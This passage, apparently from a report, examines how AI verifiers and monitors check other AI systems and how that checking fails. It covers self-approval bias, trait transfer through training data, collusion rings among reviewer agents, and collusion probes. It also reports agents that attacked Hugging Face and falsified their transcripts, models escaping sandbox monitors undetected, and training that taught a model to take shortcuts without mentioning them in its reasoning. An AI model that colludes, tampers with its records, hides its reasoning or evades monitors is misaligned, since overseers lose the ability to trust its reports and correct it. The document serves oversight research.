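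The effect was largest for bad work, so it made the models worse at telling good from bad. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random working code change above a random faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5. When models rated changes in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, or about 1 mistake in 100 comparisons. When they rated a change in the same reply that produced it, the AUROC was 0.89, or about 11 mistakes in 100. In one experiment, models were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help.

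Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a similar result for plans to defend computer networks. Across 108 comparisons, putting a judge's own name on a plan changed the plan's score by an average of 0.0. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that authorship labels can bias judges in either direction.

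Developers usually test a verifier on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced. Khullar and colleagues found much less bias on such examples, so these tests can make a verifier look more reliable than it will be when it checks its own work. A simple precaution is to ask for the verdict in a new conversation, which removes the effect of the earlier conversation but not any preference the model has for its own style.

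Khullar and colleagues doubt that this bias has the same cause as deliberate collusion, but the result can be just as bad for an overseer who relies on the verdict.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A system can also influence its verifier before any checking starts, if developers train the verifier on the system's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained another model, the student, on those lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's, although the lists contained no references to animals. Harmful behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

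The effect depended on the two models having a common origin, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the unrelated data. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One small training step, of size $\eta$, that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

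$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the data are about, and they usually move closer. If the student had started from different weights, its $J$ would be different and the product could be negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step, but it doesn't establish how much of a trait will pass to the student.

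*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If this is right, the effect may be much weaker when the whole model is trained. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't check whether the explanation applies to those models. Other experiments found the effect in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

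Suppose a company has an AI system write 50,000 practice exercises, then uses them to train a verifier for that system, starting from the same base model. If the system tends to accept a certain shortcut, the verifier might learn to accept it too, even if none of the exercises involves the shortcut. Someone who read all 50,000 would find nothing to remove. The verifier would then have a new blind spot or, worse, share a goal with the system. Until researchers establish when this effect occurs, a sensible precaution is to build the verifier from a different base model, or at least not to train it on the system's output.

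### Could separated models collude?

In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued against the common assumption that very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* says collusion is hard when there are many systems and a single defector can spoil the plan. It is also hard when the systems have different histories and opposing objectives, communicate only through a few limited channels, make each decision without memory of earlier ones, and don't know enough about the situation to plan around it. Drexler points out that engineers have other reasons to want most of these conditions. For instance, they may have several models propose answers and different models criticise them because this improves the answers.

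A simple model shows how numbers help. Suppose a verifier gains $G$ if every verifier keeps quiet about a fault, and loses $L$ if it keeps quiet and another verifier reports it. If there are $n$ others and each independently keeps quiet with probability $p$, silence is worthwhile when

$$p^n G > (1 - p^n)L.$$

With $G = L$ and $p = 0.9$, staying silent is worthwhile with six others but not with seven, because $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ is above one half and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ is below it.

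Copies of one model undermine this calculation because they can predict one another without exchanging messages, as two copies in a debate can. If one keeps quiet, the rest probably will too, whether there are two copies or 200. Critics argue that very capable systems of different kinds could also predict one another well enough to cooperate whenever all of them would gain.

Drexler claims only that developers can build groups of AI systems that are safe from collusion, so an example of a group that colludes doesn't refute him. But an overseer needs to know whether a particular group meets his conditions, and some of those conditions are hard to guarantee. Even models from different companies share many mistakes, so they may be less diverse than they look. The overseer should count copies of one model as a single verifier. A pair of debaters also has less protection against collusion than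 a large group of varied critics, because only two models have to cooperate.

### What models do when they can collude

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an academic conference at which 50 AI agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's. Two groups of five agents formed rings, whose members could give each other's papers the top score. Agents based on a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model gave that score in 83% to 100% of the cases where they could.

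Ring members also marked down outsiders' papers more often. Under one set of rules, DeepSeek agents in a ring did this in 75% of cases, and agents outside the rings did so in 12%. Ring members did this partly because they wanted the whole ring to succeed. When Li and colleagues told them to care only about their own papers, the rate fell to 39%, still about three times the outsiders' rate. For Qwen, the rates were 30% in a ring, 26% in a ring with selfish goals, and about 13% to 15% outside. Belonging to a ring seems to have made agents more hostile to outsiders, even without a reward for it.

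The researchers assigned the rings and offered collusion as an option, so these rates measure how readily models go along with collusion, not how often they would start it. When DeepSeek agents could choose their own allies, they accepted only 20% of proposed alliances. They kept 69% to 93% of the agreements they made.

Random assignment protects well against collusion when the reviewer pool is large. If a paper gets $R$ reviewers from the $A - 1$ people other than its author, and $m$ of those people are the author's allies, the chance that at least one reviewer is an ally is at most $Rm/(A-1)$. With four reviewers, 19 allies and a pool of 10,000, this is about 0.8%. But if reviewers can request particular papers, and each of the 19 allies makes a request that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is at least $1 - 0.9^{19} \approx 86\%$, however large the pool is.

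Few overseers have thousands of AI verifiers to choose from. Suppose there are ten, three of which would side with the system, and the overseer picks two at random. The overseer has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the three, but a 7% chance of picking two. Random choice therefore helps much more if both verifiers have to approve the system than if one approval is enough.

Agents have also coordinated without being asked. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate in July 2026, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weaker safeguards. The incident shows that an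 overseer can't assume separated models will stay separated, although these agents weren't verifiers.

Anderson distinguishes such incidents from a long-planned conspiracy among models. If something in a shared situation leads one copy to misbehave, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same. Anderson considers this less dangerous than a conspiracy but thinks developers underestimate it. A verifier of the same kind might go wrong at the same time as the system it checks, so Anderson recommends verifiers from a different family of models.

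### Looking for collusion inside a model

Colluding agents may never mention their plan, so some researchers look for signs of it in the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. They use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then combined the probe scores for all the agents in a group to judge whether any were colluding.

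In one test, an agent playing blackjack secretly told a partner when to raise its bets. The best method had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of four open models, although the probes had been trained only on committees. AI judges that read the conversation at the table did much worse. When Rose's team told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including the honest ones. Rose and colleagues also tested environments where agents colluded without being told to. In one of them, the agents mentioned their coordination in only two of 229 collusive episodes, so the transcripts would have given a reader little evidence of it. The probes worked only partly in these environments.

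This could be because the probes were detecting the instructions to collude rather than collusion itself. In the committees, every colluder had these instructions and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. The published method did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A new probe also trained on refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the models' input.

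They also found a problem with the timing of earlier tests. Checking for votes for the option the colluders wanted had an AUROC of 0.99 after the committee voted, but detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would have been most useful. Reading the discussion before the vote didn't help much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for that option.

Activations seem to contain some information about the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to predict the choice from the agents' activations. With the instructions removed, the probe distinguished agents that colluded from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of innocent cases, it caught 45% of collusion attempts. If one decision in 1,000 involved collusion, only about 4% of the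 alarms at that threshold would be correct.

Probes did much better, with an AUROC of 0.995, when the researchers trained the goal into the models' weights so that the models needed no instructions. This is encouraging because a model that colludes on its own wouldn't have instructions either. But Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other trace of that training. Probes also require access to a model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside overseers usually don't have it for closed ones.

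### Giving several verifiers the power to stop harm

Overseers can also arrange decisions so that a few colluders can't cause harm alone. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call a decision process $k$-oversight if, whenever it ends in harm, at least $k$ agents had a chance to prevent it. An agent had a chance if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed safety whatever the others did.

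In their example, six factories take turns dumping waste into three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and each lake can be reached by four factories. A lake's fish die only if all four dump there. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can save the fish by sending one of its three loads to each lake, because the other agent can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake gets more than three. If fish die, each agent could have prevented it, so this is 2-oversight.

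Suppose three verifiers vote in turn on whether to release an unsafe AI model, and two approvals are enough. If the first two approve it, no verifier ever had the power to stop the release alone. The other two could have outvoted the first, a no from the second would have left the decision to the third, and the third could not change the outcome after two approvals. A majority vote therefore doesn't provide even 1-oversight. If all three must approve, each has a veto and the process provides 3-oversight, but the verifiers will also block more safe models. If each independently rejects 5% of safe models, together they reject about 14%.

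A process with $(k+1)$-oversight can withstand $k$ colluding agents, because at least one agent outside the group will have a chance to prevent the harm. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions among agents provides $k$-oversight, then a division among only $k$ agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding one.

The definition covers only what agents could do, so a verifier with a veto may miss the danger, or notice it and not use the veto. Three copies of one model can satisfy the definition of 3-oversight and still all approve the same unsafe release because they share a blind spot or a goal.

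## AI systems that already check other AI systems

Records of AI verifiers used at work rarely give a false acceptance rate because, unlike researchers running experiments, the people using the verifiers usually don't know which cases are bad. These records do show problems that controlled experiments leave out, such as a verifier that breaks down without anyone noticing.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

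The fullest account concerns the OpenAI agents that worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the evidence, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

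They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' shared message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A transcript of two million tokens has roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days could finish about one and a half such transcripts.

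The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed sub-agents, which could have sub-agents of their own, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators then read what the agents had selected and summarised, and checked as much of it as they could against the transcripts. The public had to rely on the investigators as well, since it read only what they published after OpenAI had a chance to remove confidential details.

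### What went wrong in the checking

Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues also asked an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up when examined more closely. They expect that other errors remain.

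Checking a few claims by hand gives limited protection. If 5% of claims are wrong, a person who checks 20 at random has a 36% chance of finding no errors. Checking claims also doesn't reveal omissions, such as an episode that an agent never mentioned. To find those, people have to read the transcripts. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages, but only a tiny part of the whole.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it answered that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent that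 submitted the change had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the code's owner too. But the message board consisted of other agents, most of which were taking part in the attack.

The first account was already too mild, and the second opinion leaned the same way. Both reviewers ran on the same model, so their shared leaning is not surprising. An overseer who treated them as independent would have become more confident in a mistaken view.

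Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis agents had deceived them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators worried that reading about agents helping one another might give an analysis agent the idea of colluding. A model from another company might have helped to distinguish a shared tendency from deliberate deception, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential records.

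The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But they also say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. That seems right, because three people could have read so little of the material. The practical alternative was a much narrower investigation, which might have avoided the AI's errors but missed most of what happened.

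### Checks that relied less on the analysis agents

The investigators had some ways to test their evidence without relying on the analysis agents' judgement. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. To check how complete this set was, they randomly sampled messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them.

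OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Each message had to come from some agent, so comparing the two records can reveal gaps without relying on anyone's opinion of what the agents were doing. The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place, and they tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times.

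The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because some agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. An AI classifier found clear signs of tampering in 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. But the classifier missed several cases they knew about, including one by the agent that set up the message board, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

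The agents falsified their transcripts because they expected an automated grader to read them and fail the agents for cheating, although OpenAI was not running one. Such tampering would be a problem for any overseer whose only evidence is a record that the system can alter.

The estimates also depended on what the investigators counted. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of fooling the grader, put the figure at about 50%.

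The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on factories for fees, the investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and will depend on other companies for it in future.

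### A panel that could not approve anything

In formal mathematics, AI-written proofs have a verifier that people can recheck. Much current research has no formal version, so developers of AI provers need a different verifier, often another language model. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes in detail how one such system behaved over three runs, which lasted 186 hours in total and cost $5,694.

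The system worked on an open problem about communication. Alice wants to send Bob a message by exchanging bits with him, while an adversary erases some of the bits. The problem is to find the largest fraction of the bits that can be erased with Bob still able to recover the message. Earlier work had shown that one scheme survives the loss of 3/5 and that no scheme survives the loss of 2/3, but the exact limit was unknown.

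In each run, one model acted as the prover and wrote attempts at a solution. When the prover presented an attempt as complete, it went to three verifiers, all of which had to approve it: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model extracted lemmas, or intermediate results, from the attempts and the verifiers' reviews, and stored them in a library that the prover could consult in later attempts.

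Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none passed. In ten of those cases, the Claude verifier had given no verdict. Eight times the software found no usable answer in its output, and twice the connection to the model failed. The system recorded each of these as a rejection, and because approval had to be unanimous, even a perfect proof would have failed. The runs finished normally and the researchers got no warning, so these errors looked like real rejections.

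The verifier accepted nothing false only because it could accept almost nothing. This happened because it combined two rules that are reasonable on their own, rejecting any proof that nobody has managed to check and requiring unanimity. Much rarer breakdowns would still matter. If each of three verifiers independently fails to answer 10% of the time, about 27% of good proofs cannot pass. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting someone to it. An overseer could also submit a proof already known to be correct, which would have exposed this fault on nearly every try.

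Another safeguard also failed unnoticed. The system was designed to let a prover delegate work through at most five levels of helpers. This limit worked in the GPT run, but the Claude run reached eight levels and the Gemini run reached 108.

### Three approvals and a second opinion

In three of the twelve cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected. Each attempt gave the limit as exactly 2/3, and one of Gemini's reviews described the argument as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only verifier would therefore have reported a solution to an open problem three times.

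No expert judged these three attempts, so it isn't certain that they were wrong. But Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem, and presumably they would have reported any they found. If the attempts were wrong, GPT's disagreement prevented three false acceptances. Requiring a majority instead of unanimity would also have blocked them, because no other verifier approved any of the attempts.

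The reason the second opinion helped is less clear. Ten of the twelve attempts came from the run in which Gemini was the prover, and the other two came from Claude's run, so Gemini must have approved its own work in at least one of the three cases. It did reject another of its own attempts for what it called fatal flaws. The benefit could have come from using a different model, from asking any model a second time, or from not letting a model check its own work. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, and twelve cases on one problem are too few to estimate any error rate.

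### How a criticism became a lemma

The library had a different weakness. Of the 93 lemmas added during the three runs, 24 came from the verifiers' reviews, and every one of those reviews concerned a rejected attempt. When a verifier finds a mistake in a proof, it often works out what follows from the proof's own assumptions. One review pointed out that a certain equation in an attempt gives $p = 4/9$, not $5/8$ as the attempt had stated. The arithmetic is right:

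$$p = \tfrac12 - \tfrac18 p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \tfrac49.$$

But the library stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that it came from the criticism of a failed argument. A prover that retrieved it could easily treat it as an established fact about the problem. In Christianson's story of the backup key, Alice similarly misunderstands a true statement because she lacks the context that gives it meaning.

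Such lemmas spread quickly, and 174 of the 1,469 answers that provers received from the library cited at least one. Nearly all of those 174 answers went to the GPT run, whose attempts never reached the verifiers. The three runs shared a library, so comments on one model's failed proofs ended up in another model's working material.

This doesn't mean that 26% of the library was false. Some of the 24 lemmas were true but trivial, and the other 69 came from proof attempts that the verifiers had not approved either. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the 24 made later attempts worse. The model that extracted lemmas was quite good at ignoring bad proofs. It took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of eight attempts that the prover was instructed to make up as a test, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. The designers had protected the library against a bad prover but had not considered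 that the verifiers could also introduce bad material.

### How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies let agents do much of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how companies look for sabotage by these agents. Separate AI models, called monitors, read transcripts of what the agents did and flag anything suspicious. People then examine the flagged transcripts and decide how to respond. Other monitors work while an agent is running and can block an action before it does harm.

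AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, and says that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

People who examine only what a monitor flags soon find its false alarms but learn nothing about the misbehaviour it misses. If it began to miss more, they would have fewer flags to review and might think it was improving, so someone has to test it deliberately.

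On behalf of the evaluation company Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses AI internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment (an AI system running inside the developer without proper authority), and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The proposal covers whether people would notice an agent evading the monitors, but not barriers that might limit the damage.

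Claims about coverage and detection need different evidence. An evaluator could check coverage by comparing the company's list of agent runs with the list of transcripts its monitors received, and check detection by staging some misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors flag. Both matter because an agent can escape notice by working where there is no monitor or by fooling one. If monitors cover 95% of the work and catch 80% of the misbehaviour in it, they catch 76% of all misbehaviour, provided that misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. An agent that knew which 5% was unmonitored could avoid the monitors completely by misbehaving only there.

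Trust in the monitors is much harder to establish, because testing them with staged misbehaviour cannot rule out collusion with the systems they monitor. An evaluator would want to know how the company trained the monitor, who can change it, and whether a monitor from a different family of models catches anything the first one misses.

Outsiders have begun this kind of work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six evaluators would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. In October, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue, one of which is that such reasoning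 would be detectable.

OpenAI has agreed that the evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which could make their reports much easier to interpret. The audits of Symantec never mentioned that the audits of its partners were missing, so readers had no reason to ask about them. But the evaluators' access to OpenAI is still limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of four outside assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores what they find. This pilot is too new to judge by its results, as are the outside auditors that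 six companies have promised to hire by the end of December.

### Four links between the public and Anthropic's models

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. That claim rests partly on evidence from monitors. The result is a longer chain, in which Anthropic relies on the monitors when it assesses its models, METR relies on Anthropic's report and on material the company shows it, and the public relies on METR.

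METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR agreed with Anthropic, but its agreement did not confirm that the monitoring works. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this judgment because they have not seen the examples. But METR went further than KPMG did with Symantec's partners, since it looked at some of the evidence behind the report as well as the report itself.

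Weak monitoring matters because an overseer can infer less from finding nothing. Suppose that before looking at the monitors' results, the overseer sees a 10% chance that a model is seriously misbehaving. If the monitors would catch such behaviour 90% of the time and they report nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

If the monitors would catch serious misbehaviour only 30% of the time, the probability of such misbehaviour falls only to about 7%. A claim that they found none would read the same in both cases.

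Limited capability is a good reason to think the risk is low, but it becomes a weaker one as models become more capable. If a later model could cause a catastrophe, the argument for low risk would have to rest on safeguards and alignment training, which METR found less convincing. An overseer should therefore not apply METR's conclusion about July's models to their successors.

### What monitors can still see

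When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release, it measures how easy they are to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this property, monitorability, as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how this kind of oversight might deteriorate, based partly on interviews with 25 experts. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

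A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The reasoning is often more informative, because an agent may write down a plan before doing anything suspicious. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors that read the reasoning were more effective in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions.

The institute's tests suggest that models' written reasoning may become less informative. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model solved problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also plan something harmful without leaving a trace in its written reasoning,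 although a mathematics test does not show that any model has done so.

Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so for tens of thousands of words. These results measure ability, and the institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without instructions.

In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach and do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The 16% figure is the better guide to the risk from a model that behaves as this one did, but 45% is the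 better guide for a model that wants to escape, because refusals are no protection against it.

Neither figure is the monitor's false acceptance rate. The other 55% of attempts include any that failed to escape as well as those the monitor caught, so the monitor may have missed more than 45% of successful escapes. The researchers also used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The trend isn't perfectly steady, since the most recent model in the test, whose developer the institute did not name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

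The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore stop some escapes and force the others to involve more steps that a monitor can notice. Companies that rely on monitors should be wary of treating them as a substitute for strong sandboxes.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. Monitors may therefore improve as models become more capable, but even a better monitor cannot read a plan that the agent never wrote down. AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether a monitor was watching, so tests in which a model knows about the monitor may give a poor idea of what it does elsewhere. 凤凰网科技 reports the institute's view that monitoring is still useful but that nothing suggests the decline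 in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers can also damage this evidence through training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat less or to cheat without writing about it.

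*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. On these figures, the total number of shortcuts fell by about 45%, while the number of unmentioned ones rose by about three-quarters, from about 11 to about 20 for every 100 shortcuts taken before the accident.

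A monitor that read only the reasoning and recognised every shortcut the model mentioned would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the accident and more than one in three afterwards. It would also have flagged far fewer shortcuts after the accident, so people who judged the training by the number of flags would have thought it more successful than it was. The monitor would have been as accurate as before at recognising the shortcuts mentioned, but the penalty had changed the reasoning it read.

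Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was one training run, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or other penalties. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that process supervision, which trains a model on the steps it takes as well as on its final answer, has been proposed as a way to make models safer. Future research might show that it is worth using even if the reasoning becomes harder to monitor. A developer that used it would then need another way to find shortcuts. Google must have had one, because it counted shortcuts that its model never mentioned.
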